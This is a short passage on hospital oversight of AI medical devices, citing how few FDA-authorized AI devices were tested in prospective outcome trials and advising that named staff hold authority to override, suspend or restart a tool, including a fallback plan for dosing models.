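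Hospitals can't substitute FDA authorization for their own tests. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search could have missed unregistered studies, but not enough to change the conclusion.

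A hospital that finds a fault in a model needs someone with the power to act on it. Schabacker advises deciding who that is before a tool goes into use. According to Health Data Management, named people should be responsible for overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding when it is safe to switch on again. For a dosing model, the plan should also specify what replaces it. A model whose predictions are off by 30% may still be safer than giving everyone the same dose, so switching it off without extra drug-level tests could leave patients worse off.
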